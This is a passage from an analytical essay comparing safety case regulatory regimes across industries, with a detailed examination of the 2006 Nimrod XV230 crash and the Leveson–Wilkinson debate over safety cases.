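| Norwegian offshore | An application for consent to certain activities | Whether to give consent |
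| American onshore process safety | A hazard analysis and a management programme | Nothing |
| British railways, 1994–2006 | A railway safety case | Whether to accept it, though at first the company in charge of the track decided for train operators |
| British railways since 2006 | A safety management system | Whether to issue a safety certificate or authorisation |

Nuclear licensing puts more weight on the company's own procedures than the offshore rules do. *LC 14*, ONR's January 2026 guide to the fourteenth standard licence condition, explains that a company must have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases at every stage from design to decommissioning. ONR can choose parts of those arrangements to approve, and the company then needs ONR's agreement to change those parts. Other conditions require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety,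 and adequate safety documents for construction, modification, commissioning and decommissioning.

ONR regulates much of the reasoning indirectly, by checking that the company can criticise its own work. Companies must sort their safety documents by how much harm could follow if the work were done badly. For the most serious categories, assessors who neither wrote the case nor run the plant may have to examine it before the company's nuclear safety committee considers it. An offshore operator also needs independent verification, but the regulator makes its formal decision on the submitted case.

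The onshore chemical rules, known as COMAH (Control of Major Accident Hazards), are less demanding in that the regulator does not formally accept a company's safety report. It examines the report, tells the company its conclusions, and can prohibit operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient. The lack of formal acceptance may have contributed to the weak demonstrations that Conlin and colleagues found in COMAH reports, although they also criticised railway safety cases, which did need acceptance.

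Norway's offshore rules mostly set goals, as Britain's do. An operator needs the regulator's consent before steps such as drilling an exploration well or bringing a platform into use. By consenting, the regulator expresses confidence that the operator can do the work within the rules, but it does not accept a safety case for the installation. A country can therefore have goal-setting law without a safety case regime in the British sense.

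American process safety rules resemble the first part of a British safety case, and Hopkins points out that they also require companies to consult employees when analysing hazards. No official judges the analysis before the plant starts up, so an inspector may not discover that it is poor until the plant has been running for years.

British railways are the only example here of an industry that adopted safety cases and then gave them up. The government introduced them in 1994 as it broke up and privatised the national railway. The company that controlled the track reviewed and approved the train operators' cases. Sujan and colleagues suggest this may have made companies cooperate when they could easily have stopped talking to each other. The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 instead require operators to maintain a safety management system and obtain a certificate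 or authorisation based on it. Operators still have to manage risk and satisfy a regulator, but the law no longer requires a document called a safety case.

### The regulator's competence, and Steinzor's objection

Hopkins wants inspectors who understand how accidents happen and can talk to company risk managers as equals, which means paying them much more than regulators traditionally pay. Sujan and colleagues found that many industries had poorly defined criteria for accepting safety cases, and that regulators could struggle to build expertise because each case contained different arguments and evidence.

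In 2011 Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, used this problem to argue against importing the British regime. As Sujan and colleagues summarise her argument, the American petrochemical industry should not adopt safety cases because its regulator lacked adequate resources. Under such a regulator, a company could meet its legal duty by submitting an argument that nobody had the time or knowledge to challenge.

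Peter Wilkinson, who worked for HSE's offshore division after Piper Alpha and later helped to design Australia's offshore regulator, disagrees about the remedy. In a review of Leveson's paper *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, which has the same title as the paper, he argues that regulators in Britain and Australia deal with biased safety cases by challenging them rigorously. He thought that regulators in both countries had higher status and better pay than their American counterparts, at least in the past. Hopkins likewise counts a competent regulator among the features the United States lacked, so neither he nor Wilkinson disputes Steinzor's premise that the American regulator is weak. They conclude that the United States should build a better one, whereas Steinzor treats the weakness as a reason to keep safety cases out.

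It is less clear whether weak regulators do better with prescriptive rules. Before Piper Alpha, the Department of Energy had too few inspectors, and Cullen (quoted by Dobson) found them "inadequately trained, guided and led". They were not assessing safety cases at the time. Still, an official with little training can check whether a required valve exists more easily than whether a company has found all its hazards. Steinzor's objection is therefore strongest against a country that would replace simple, enforceable rules with safety cases before hiring people who can judge them.

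### Capture, secrecy and cost

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Critics have some reason to suspect it in the offshore regime. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *INDUSTRY EMBRACES CULLEN REPORT RECOMMENDATIONS*, the operators' association had itself proposed to the inquiry both formal safety assessments and a single regulator. Under the 2015 regulations, companies must help prepare guidance on best practice. If inspectors use good practice to judge whether risks are ALARP, companies are helping to write the standard applied to them.

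HSE also charges companies for its work, and in April 2026 it raised its hourly rates to recover the full cost (HSE, 2026). A regulator funded in this way depends less on annual government budgets, which partly answers Steinzor, but it receives money from the companies whose cases it may reject.

Wilkinson rejects the suggestion that industry wanted safety cases because they were cheap or convenient. Companies had to take on much more responsibility than before, and Cullen recommended the regime after a careful inquiry because he thought prescriptive rules alone would not be enough. The operators' association expected its members' safety spending since the disaster to reach £750 million by the end of 1990, before the regulations existed. This spending makes a cynical explanation less likely, though large companies may still welcome expensive rules that they can influence.

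Cullen also moved offshore safety out of the energy department, although Wakeham told Parliament that he had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. The separation has been less complete since 2015, when HSE began sharing formal authority over oil and gas safety cases with the Secretary of State, whose officials deal with the environmental side. HSE alone is responsible for carbon storage and hydrogen.

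Safety cases are usually confidential, as Sujan and colleagues note, so people outside the company and the regulator can't check whether officials accepted a weak argument. Workers have better access because the 2015 regulations require the company to keep the current case on the installation. The company must also tell workers how to report safety concerns confidentially to the regulator. These rules help the people most exposed to a fire, if they can understand the case and feel free to object, but do little for a coastal town that an oil spill would damage.

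HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) estimated that companies would spend between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995, at the lower end of the official forecast. Managers complained about paperwork, and drilling companies doubted that rules written after a fire on a production platform suited them. One drilling company had to write separate safety cases for rigs of identical design.

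Updating an established regime costs far less. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019), an official review of the 2015 regulations, put the cost of moving 320 installations to the new rules at about £43 million, or roughly £134,000 each. The regulator's assessment charges added about £2.6 million, or £8,000 per installation.

In the United States, cost-benefit analysis is a further legal obstacle. Hopkins explains that the White House budget office subjects new regulations to it and emphasises numerical proof that the benefits exceed the costs. He thinks nobody can provide this proof for a regime meant to prevent rare disasters. HSE's economists did produce a cost-benefit analysis before the 1992 regulations, but checking afterwards whether the forecast benefits were real is much harder.

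### Evaluations of the regimes

For its 1995 evaluation, HSE commissioned researchers in Aberdeen to interview managers at 21 companies. Most thought the regulations had improved how the industry managed safety. Nine of the 21 said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. It is therefore hard to separate the law's effect from that of the Piper Alpha disaster, which had frightened companies across the North Sea.

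HSE also reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk", based on its own study of the risk figures in a limited number of safety cases. The companies had calculated those figures for documents they wanted HSE to accept. The figures therefore show that companies expected their changes to make platforms safer, but not that accidents became rarer.

In 2003 the consultancy Vectra carried out a literature review for HSE on the regime's perceived benefits and disadvantages. Wilkinson quotes the review's main conclusions. Vectra found good support for the claim that the regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, mainly because companies had to examine their operations systematically, in some cases for the first time. Opinions on safety culture were mixed but generally positive. Some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost, and in one or two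 instances there were suggestions that the regime could make continued operation uneconomic.

Vectra's most useful finding is that some companies had never examined their hazards this way before. This suggests that safety cases can help most when an industry first adopts them, and it fits Conlin and colleagues' view that the thinking may stagnate later. But people's perceptions of a law are indirect evidence of its effect, especially when they have spent years complying with it.

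Burger faced the same problem in 2019. In Burger's surveys, 20 of 21 respondents to the duty-holder survey, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. Burger concluded that the regime had achieved its objective. The samples were small, however, and Burger recruited the duty-holder group through trade associations. Few of those surveyed were likely to have worked under a modern alternative. The criticisms are notable because they came from people who generally supported the regime. Many thought that safety cases kept growing and becoming less usable, and the one duty holder who disagreed described the safety case as something "few people read".

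Hopkins reports that a 2006 evaluation of the COMAH rules, also commissioned by HSE, found no direct evidence that the rules were reducing the risk of major accidents. The evaluators added that they would not expect statistics to show an effect on events so rare.

Some invented figures show how severe this problem is. Suppose that 320 installations each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster every year, and that a good regime would halve it. Over 30 years, the expected number of disasters is 0.96 without the regime and 0.48 with it. The chance of no disasters is about 38% without the regime and 62% with it. Thirty years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the regime works, and a single disaster would not prove that it had failed. The same difficulty affects the separate dispute over whether offshore industries with safety cases have more accidents than others.

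Sujan and colleagues studied six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Experts in each industry reviewed its literature between January and March 2011, two other experts checked each review, and the findings were discussed at a workshop. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that these rapid reviews could miss information or introduce bias. They also included only areas where safety cases had played an important role.

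No empirical evidence was found, apart from case studies and anecdotes, that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted safety cases because stating the reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit. Aircraft certification does not require safety cases, yet airliners have extremely low accident rates. This shows that an industry can become very safe without a safety case regime, though other industries may lack aviation's long experience and slow pace of change.

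The railway findings show how hard it is to attribute an improved safety record to a regime. Significant train accidents per mile were already falling before the industry adopted safety cases in 1994, and they continued to fall afterwards. Sujan and colleagues thought the regime had probably helped to maintain this trend while privatisation was disrupting the industry. But the railway's owners, contracts and management changed at the same time as its safety law.

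## The Nimrod safety case and its three failures

Accident records reveal little about whether safety cases work, but an inquiry into a single crash can show in detail how one failed. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had completed a safety case for its Nimrods in March 2005.

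In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and entered the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment in the lower fuselage. There it touched a duct carrying air at about 400 degrees. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems, the manufacturer, as saying that the cause "will never finally be determined". This is partly fair, since most of the wreckage disappeared and the fuel could have come from a leaking pipe coupling instead. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and the safety case was wrong about the duct wherever the fuel came from.

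The danger had built up in three steps. The original manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. Its successor connected an air-conditioning unit to the duct in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the current guidance for British military aircraft, points out that quite possibly nothing on XV230 broke. The valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed. Maintenance crews look for broken parts, so they could have inspected the aircraft perfectly and still missed the hazard. Someone had to think about what the parts could do together, which is what people who write a safety argument are supposed to do.

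### The argument

According to Haddon-Cave, almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In Toulmin's terms, the flying record was the data and the aircraft's safety was the claim. The unwritten warrant was that an aircraft with such a record has no serious undiscovered faults.

That warrant was weak because the record belonged partly to a different aircraft. When work on the safety case began in 2001, Nimrods had flown with permanent refuelling equipment for only about 12 years, and the RAF had been using them more heavily since the late 1990s. Some invented figures show how little those 12 years could prove. Suppose that the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, and that fuel overflowing onto the duct would destroy one aircraft every 200,000 hours on average. The expected number of losses over 12 years would be 0.6, and the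 chance of having none would be

e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55.

A fleet with this fatal fault would therefore more likely than not have a clean record. The Nimrod's record was not clean, since aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s and people had come to treat the leaks as normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was being prepared, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

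According to the Review's executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for more work. The fatal hazard, a fire started by the duct (Hazard H73), was in both groups. The MOD's Nimrod project team had to settle the outstanding hazards in the third phase, and it rated H73 "Tolerable".

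The safety case missed the route by which overflowing fuel could reach the duct, although crews had already seen fuel escape during refuelling and run back along the fuselage. But it did list a fire at the duct, and wrongly rated that hazard "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave's statement that the safety case "missed the key dangers", and Hopkins's that it failed to identify them, are therefore only partly true. The wrong rating did more harm than the blank entry, because a reader who finds an open hazard knows that the argument is unfinished, but would take "Tolerable" for a conclusion.

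The reasoning about the fire also depended on false statements about the aircraft. The next table compares four of them with the facts the Military Aviation Authority gives.

| What the authors stated | What was true | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| The affected zone had fire detection and suppression | It had neither | Anyone with the drawings or access to the aircraft |
| The duct was in use only when the engines started | It was routinely in use during flight | Aircrew |
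| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some ducting had none | Maintenance crews |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Maintenance crews |

If the last estimate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 Nimrods in the air day and night. The estimate may have been for a single coupling, which would make it less absurd because an aircraft has many couplings, but the Military Aviation Authority calls it far too optimistic either way.

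These mistakes were false statements in the evidence, not subtle errors of logic. A reviewer could have drawn the argument in GSN, or translated it into symbolic logic, and found that the conclusion followed well enough from the evidence cited. The false claim about fire suppression was particularly harmful, because a reader who believed the aircraft could put out a fire had less reason to ask how one might start.

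### The report

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that the MOD had outsourced the safety case "entirely" to the manufacturer. This exaggerates a little, since the MOD's own team completed the third phase and made the fatal judgement about H73. But the team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and had not read BAE's reports carefully. Haddon-Cave described the problem better in the Review, where he accused the team of having "outsourced its thinking". A company can hire someone to write a report and still check it, as ONR expects of nuclear operators.

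The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It produced a large amount of paper that the people who flew and repaired the aircraft did not use. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Scottish base of the Nimrod MR2 fleet, had helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Staff there would have struggled to read it anyway, because it could be accessed in full only from one computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton, in the north of England.

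These faults kept people from correcting the argument. An aircrew member who read that the duct was used only during engine start would have known at once that this was wrong. A shorter report with the same mistake would not by itself have made the aircraft safer, but someone who could spot the mistake might have read it.

Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", a culture in which people produce documents that declare a system safe instead of doing the work that would make it safe. A long, badly written report is not paper safety if engineers are fixing the hazards it describes. At Kinloss nobody was fixing the duct, and the safety case gave the people responsible for the fleet a reason to believe it did not need fixing.

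### The regime

MOD regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002, but they did not require anyone outside the MOD to accept the Nimrod's. Hopkins recounts that the MOD itself approved it at a "customer acceptance conference". In 2017, Haddon-Cave recalled the conference as a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The MOD had engaged QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser, but QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the crucial handover meeting and later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. The project team had also failed to appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case properly. Haddon-Cave also found that BAE's representatives had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards remained open, and had given their customer the impression that the job was complete, although the reports showed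 that it was not.

The MOD had been removing other checks for years. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, traces this to the government's 1998 defence review and the reorganisations that followed. The part of the MOD that supported aircraft in service had to cut costs by 20% in five years. Over the same period the MOD abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, lost its Inspectorate of Flight Safety and stopped full airworthiness audits. It also removed a layer of senior officers from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness, after which the head of the Nimrod project team felt "abandoned".

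In July 1998 a team that had reviewed the Nimrod fleet's airworthiness warned that crews were trying to keep up their old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The team gave this warning before the MOD had begun to write a safety case, so a better-argued report might have been dismissed too.

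### The twelve shortcomings

Haddon-Cave also listed a dozen shortcomings that he considered common in military safety cases. The table sorts them by argument, report and regime, which he did not do. Five of the twelve belong under two headings each.

| Shortcoming | What goes wrong | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic length | Authors add repetitive detail, often to justify an invoice | Report |
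| Obscure language | Readers cannot understand the text | Report |
| Wood for the trees | Authors treat trivial and catastrophic hazards alike | Argument and report |
| Archaeology | Authors of safety cases for old equipment dig up decades-old design and compliance documents | Argument and report |
| Routine outsourcing | Consultants write about equipment they may never have seen | Argument and report |
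| Lack of operator input | The people who know the equipment best do not contribute | Argument and report |
| Disproportionate cost | The work costs more than the risks or modifications justify | Report |
| Ignoring age | Authors describe the aircraft as designed, without its wear and deterioration | Argument |
| Compliance only | Authors fill in a standard format to satisfy the rules | Report and regime |
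| Audits of process | Auditors check procedures and neglect the substance | Regime |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Authors set out to show that the equipment is safe | Argument |
| Not a living document | Nobody uses or updates the report | Report |

Nine of the twelve items on the list concern the report at least partly, six concern the argument and only two concern the regime, so Nimrod looks mainly like a problem of bad documents. The list has also circulated more widely than the rest of the Review. ONR, for example, devoted an appendix to it in an earlier version of its guide for nuclear inspectors. Haddon-Cave thought it just as serious that the MOD approved its own work, but someone who knew only the list might conclude that the remedy was to write shorter reports and involve the crew.

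The items under two headings are also the most likely to do harm, because a fault in how people produce the report becomes a fault in its reasoning. Lack of operator input is the clearest example. Because the Nimrod safety case lacked input from aircrew, it got the duct wrong.

### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep safety cases, provided it brought them in-house and slimmed them down. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. This followed advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, who thought authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and show where more work was needed. They also thought it was counter-productive to reconstruct the safety case that an aircraft's designers should have written decades earlier, and better to start from how people actually operated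 the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave proposed the definition "A Risk Case is reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP." It would have replaced the one in the MOD's safety standard, which called for "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". His wording improves the claim but no longer mentions an argument or evidence. A team could treat a signature at the end of a meeting as "reasonable confirmation", and the Nimrod team had already provided such a signature. The new name would not have prevented the team's worst mistake either, because rating H73 "Tolerable" was already a claim about a managed risk.

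His six principles for the report were that a Risk Case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He recommended larger changes to the regime, including a single airworthiness regulator with authority over all three services, its own protected budget, and offices separate from the organisations that bought and flew the aircraft. He also wanted the MOD to name individual duty holders at three levels, from the top of each service down to the unit.

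The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* recorded what the MOD had done by 2012. The table combines its findings with the current manual.

| Recommendation | Aimed at | What the MOD did |
|---|---|---|
| Rename and redefine safety cases as Risk Cases | Argument | Kept the name "safety case" in its manual, and a definition very close to the old one |
| Give operators and maintainers a major role | Argument and report | Made a senior commander in the operating organisation responsible for the safety case of an aircraft in military service |
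| Make the report shorter and clearer | Report | Issued new rules on safety case principles |
| Stop outsourcing to industry | Report and regime | Gave ownership to the services for the aircraft they operate, and to approved contractors for those they operate |
| Set up an independent regulator | Regime | Created the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010 |
| Have the regulator own each Risk Case | Regime | Declined; the regulator audits safety cases but does not own them |

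The MOD was right to decline the last proposal, because a regulator that owned the Risk Case would have been judging its own work, which was close to the original fault. Under the arrangement the MOD chose, one party makes the case and another challenges it, as in the offshore regime. The MOD also kept the word "argument" in its definition of a safety case, and its manual now distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report that summarises it.

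Industry still has a role. According to AIN's *Teething Troubles Beset New UK Military Air Safety Regime* (2014), the new regulator objected to companies having "sole intellectual ownership of airworthiness". The word "sole" still allows the manufacturer some part, which is sensible because BAE's engineers presumably knew things about the Nimrod's design that nobody at Kinloss did.

The new regulator is more independent than a project team approving its own paperwork, but less separate from those it regulates than HSE is from an oil company. Atherton (2014), in *The UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA)*, reports that it had a staff of 250, 60% of them military, under an RAF officer who answered to the Defence Secretary. The MOD therefore still both creates the risk and regulates it, through separate parts of the organisation. In 2012 the audit panel found that people with safety responsibilities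 recognised the regulator's independence, but also that it had been short of staff since it opened.

### Two readings of Nimrod

Nimrod can be read as discrediting safety cases. The MOD spent four years on one, and it gave people false confidence in an aircraft in which 14 people later died. Haddon-Cave said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous".

A critic who reads it this way has to assume that the Nimrod safety case was typical and that its faults came from the method. Some evidence supports the first assumption, since Haddon-Cave described his twelve shortcomings as general and Cullen had heard similar complaints about railways. The second is harder to defend. The design faults were introduced between 1969 and 1989, and the MOD's older airworthiness management had failed to remove them for years before anyone wrote a safety case. The critic would have to show that the same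 people, under the same pressure to save money, would have found the hazard by another method, or that the safety case stopped them from doing something better. The false claim about fire suppression may have discouraged further checks, but Haddon-Cave blamed the loss of the MOD's other safeguards mainly on cuts and reorganisation.

Haddon-Cave did not draw the critic's conclusion. In the Review he called the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and argued that a careful one would have prevented it. In 2017 he told nuclear engineers that safety cases were "invaluable" and "here to stay", but warned that people could use them as a comfort blanket. His opinion deserves weight because he knew the worst example better than almost anyone. It remains an opinion because he could not test whether a more careful team, working from 2001 to 2005, would have prevented the accident.

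Hopkins sees Nimrod as showing what happens without independent scrutiny. He writes that a safety case "may not be worth the paper it is written on" unless an independent regulator examines it. Wilkinson seems to agree, calling Nimrod a failure of "what was called a safety case regime", and he complains that Leveson gives Nimrod too much space.

This reading assumes that a competent regulator would have found the errors and acted on them, which is more plausible for some errors than for others. A regulator who read BAE's reports would have noticed that 40% of the hazards were open. One who visited Kinloss and talked to the crew could have learned that the duct was hot in flight. The overflow route would have been harder to find, because the safety case did not mention it and an inspector would have had to think of it independently. Independence alone would not have been enough, since QinetiQ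 was a separate organisation with the job of checking and had not read the reports. A regulator would also have needed the nerve to ground aircraft that the RAF was relying on in Afghanistan and Iraq.

The years after 2010 provide a partial test of Hopkins's view. The Military Aviation Authority reports that safety cases were still too often stores of evidence, with no coherent argument linking the evidence to the claim. It commissioned research on the problem, which led in 2016 to recommendations for clearer rules. This supports Hopkins in that a regulator noticed the weakness and acted on it before another aircraft exploded. It also shows that having a regulator to read safety cases is not enough to make people write good arguments.

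Hopkins's reading could excuse any failure. After each accident, a defender could say the regulator must have been too weak, too close to the operator or too busy, since a competent one would have caught the mistake. If "competent" just means that the regulator caught the error, no accident can count against safety cases. British railways, for example, had a safety case regime when the trains collided at Ladbroke Grove, but a defender could point to the weak audits that Cullen heard about.

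Hopkins avoids this for Nimrod, because anyone could have found out before the crash that no external regulator had examined the safety case. Other defenders would have to be as specific. They could say in advance that scrutiny means review by an outside body that can refuse the submission, has enough qualified staff to read all of it, and makes visits to check it against the equipment. An accident caused by a hazard that such a body had reviewed and accepted would then be evidence against their view.

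The reading does not excuse the people involved either. Haddon-Cave wrote that the cuts and reorganisation went some way to explaining the personal failures in the project team, "whilst not excusing" them, and he criticised named individuals at BAE, QinetiQ and the MOD. Engineers described a fire suppression system that did not exist. A regulator might have caught the error, but the engineers could have found it themselves by looking in the bay.

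## Leveson's critique and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor with more than 30 years' experience in system safety engineering, treats the Nimrod crash as evidence against safety cases in general. Her best-known criticism, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, appeared in November 2011, while Americans were debating how to regulate offshore drilling after the Macondo blowout. Wilkinson replied that December with a review, which he revised in 2014.

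The exchange mattered to policymakers. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, listed both papers among its *Working Papers on the Safety Case Regulatory Model and its Attributes*. After a pipe ruptured and caught fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012, the CSB's staff argued in the *Chevron Richmond Refinery Regulatory Report* (2014) for putting California's refineries under a safety case regime. Leveson and Wilkinson both had a stake in the debate. Leveson co-owned a company that sold safety engineering services, and Wilkinson was a consultant who had helped design two of the regimes he was defending and was advising the CSB on the Macondo disaster.

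### Seven claims and their targets

Leveson complained, as Kelly had, that people define "safety case" in too many ways. She uses "assurance case" as the general term and keeps "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe. Her definition leaves out the regulator, who is central to Hopkins's. Wilkinson uses the term in Hopkins's sense, and much of his disagreement with Leveson comes from this difference in definition.

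However, Leveson does not always keep to her own definition. The table sorts seven of her claims. They come from her 2011 paper, her testimony on offshore drilling that year, which MIT published, and her 2014 messages to the System Safety mailing list in the thread *NYTimes*.

| Claim | Support she offers | Target |
|---|---|---|
| People who set out to show that a system is safe neglect evidence that it is not | The general human tendency to confirmation bias | Argument |
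| Companies try to assure safety after they have finished the design | Her view of current practice | Argument |
| Employees write elaborate documents instead of making the system safe | Nimrod | Report |
| Offshore oil has had much higher accident rates under safety cases | None | Regime |
| The industries with the best records do not use safety cases | The US Navy's submarine safety programme | Regime |
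| Some companies want safety cases so that they can escape strict procedures | Calls from officials, company lawyers and engineers | Regime |
| The United States cannot find or pay for regulators who could judge the arguments | Her own judgement | Regime |

Only two of Leveson's seven criticisms are about arguments, and four are about regimes. Readers have therefore taken different criticisms from her paper. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* credits her only with the point about confirmation bias, while Wilkinson thought Leveson's paper had attracted attention mainly for what it said about accident rates.

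Leveson also pointed out that a law requiring companies to write a safety case is itself prescriptive. Wilkinson considered this true only "in a narrow, academic sense", because the law sets rules for the contents and leaves the argument to the company. But the point matters more in practice than he allows. Conlin and colleagues described companies that covered the required topics but argued for few of them, so a company can treat a goal-setting law as a form to fill in. Wilkinson had a stronger objection to her description of goals as measurable outcomes, such as a risk target, since the British ALARP duty is a goal without a numerical target.

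Leveson and Wilkinson also disagreed about motives. Leveson suggested that pressure from the regulated companies often lay behind American interest in performance-based rules, and Wilkinson answered with the history of Cullen's inquiry. In 2014 Leveson added that some American companies, mostly in industries with a poor safety culture, hoped to use safety cases to get rid of existing standards and save money on hazard analysis. Wilkinson's history cannot refute this, because those companies may have wanted something quite different from what Cullen wanted in 1990. But Leveson had heard it from people who contacted her because of her paper, who probably already shared her doubts.

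### Bias and late arguments

Leveson's remedy for confirmation bias is a prescribed process. She wrote in 2014 that engineers who have to follow one do not choose what information to give the regulator, so they cannot leave out the bad news. Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, disagreed because he thought the bias affected every kind of regulation. Developers always present evidence to a regulator and can always select it. Even a beautifully documented review may have been useless. He asked Leveson for a real case where prescriptive rules had reduced the bias. She did not give one, and left the discussion for lack of time.

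Chevron's refinery is a case of the kind Chambers wanted, although it counts against Leveson. California law required Chevron to analyse the hazards of its crude oil unit, and the company did so in 2009. According to the CSB's staff, the analysts listed safeguards such as effective maintenance and inspection programmes but did not evaluate whether any of them worked, which the law did not require. They also did not identify corrosion as a possible cause of a leak in the pipe that later ruptured. Chevron had carried out the prescribed activity, and its analysis was still far too optimistic. Leveson could answer that California's rules were too loose, and perhaps they were, but then it matters how specific the prescribed process is. A rule requiring monthly tests of every gas detector leaves little room for bias, but Leveson also wants companies to do hazard analysis, and a rule that simply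 requires them to analyse hazards leaves plenty.

Leveson and Chambers disagreed partly because they meant different things by "safety case". Chambers's project had employed 50 people for three years, and its safety case set out what they had planned, what they had done and where to find the evidence, with most of the detail in a hazard log. A railway standard required him to write it. Leveson had no objection to this kind of report, but replied that everyone writes a final report and that it needs no special name. She opposed the use of an argument that a company offers under goal-setting rules, which let the company decide how to meet the goal.

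Leveson has since concentrated on when companies make their arguments. In July 2020 she published a white paper on the limitations of safety assurance and GSN. In her summary in *Nancy's White Papers*, she objects to the effort put into assuring a system after its design is complete, and promises alternatives. By that stage engineers can do little with a bad finding except explain it away or ask for an expensive redesign, so the company has a strong reason to prefer good findings. Hawkins, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, agrees that late assurance makes confirmation bias more likely. He accepts three of her criticisms, about bias, lateness and paperwork, and treats them as faults in how people work.

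Hawkins and Wilkinson therefore answer the charge of bias differently. Hawkins wants the authors to challenge their own argument while they can still change the system, which a company could do even in a country with no safety case law. Wilkinson relies on a sceptical regulator to challenge the argument afterwards, which leaves the authors as biased as before.

Another of Leveson's criticisms is harder for either man to answer because it concerns the hazard analysis on which a safety argument rests. In her testimony she described accidents as failures of control, which can arise from interactions among parts that have not failed. The Nimrod fire fits this description. In a 2019 white paper she argued that bowtie diagrams and other tools based on simple chains of cause and effect omit the most important causes and underestimate risk. She called bowties the "least powerful and least useful"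 diagrams available. Hopkins recommends that inspectors start from a company's bowties. If Leveson is right, an inspector who follows his advice could confirm that every control in the diagram works and still miss the most important hazard.

None of this rules out safety arguments. An engineer could find the hazards with Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and then argue from the results. She says that designing a system around STPA would make it easier to assure and might help with certification. Her objection in the later papers is to leaving assurance until the end and basing it on weak hazard analysis.

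### The Navy's submarines

Leveson's favourite example of safety without safety cases is SUBSAFE, which the US Navy created after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. Before then, she testified, the Navy had lost a submarine every two to three years on average, and in the 48 years since it had lost none. The second figure is slightly wrong. The *Scorpion* sank in 1968, although the Navy had not certified it under SUBSAFE. Even counting the *Scorpion*, the improvement was much too large to be luck. At one loss every three years, the expected number over 48 years would be 16, and the chance of losing one submarine or none would be

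(1 + 16) × e^(−16) ≈ 0.000002,

or about two in a million.

The SUBSAFE example shows that a dangerous technology can become very safe without safety cases, but not that safety cases do harm or that SUBSAFE would suit an oil company.

Wilkinson doubted that the Navy's approach would suit the offshore industry. The Navy has a few classes of submarine and runs them all itself. Offshore, many different companies operate floating drilling rigs, fixed steel platforms and oil storage vessels that resemble converted tankers. Even platforms that look alike usually have their own designs and equipment. He thought prescription was possible only because the submarine fleet was uniform. Rushby describes the same weakness in aircraft standards, which set a solid minimum but can fit a particular system badly. This is a good objection to copying the Navy's technical rules but a weaker one to copying its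 habits, since an oil company can check critical work just as strictly whatever its platforms look like.

SUBSAFE is also hard to reconcile with Hopkins's view that an external regulator is essential. The Navy both operates the submarines and runs the programme that certifies them, yet its record is excellent. The Ministry of Defence had a similar arrangement for the Nimrod and failed. Chambers, who agreed with Leveson about SUBSAFE, attributed its success to organisational culture and the people employed. If he is right, the comparison provides little evidence about whether anyone should write a safety case.

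### The dispute over accident rates

Leveson wrote that some industries using safety cases "have experienced much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil exploration and production as her example. Wilkinson objected that she cited no source and that published data, such as those for the North Sea, did not support her claim.

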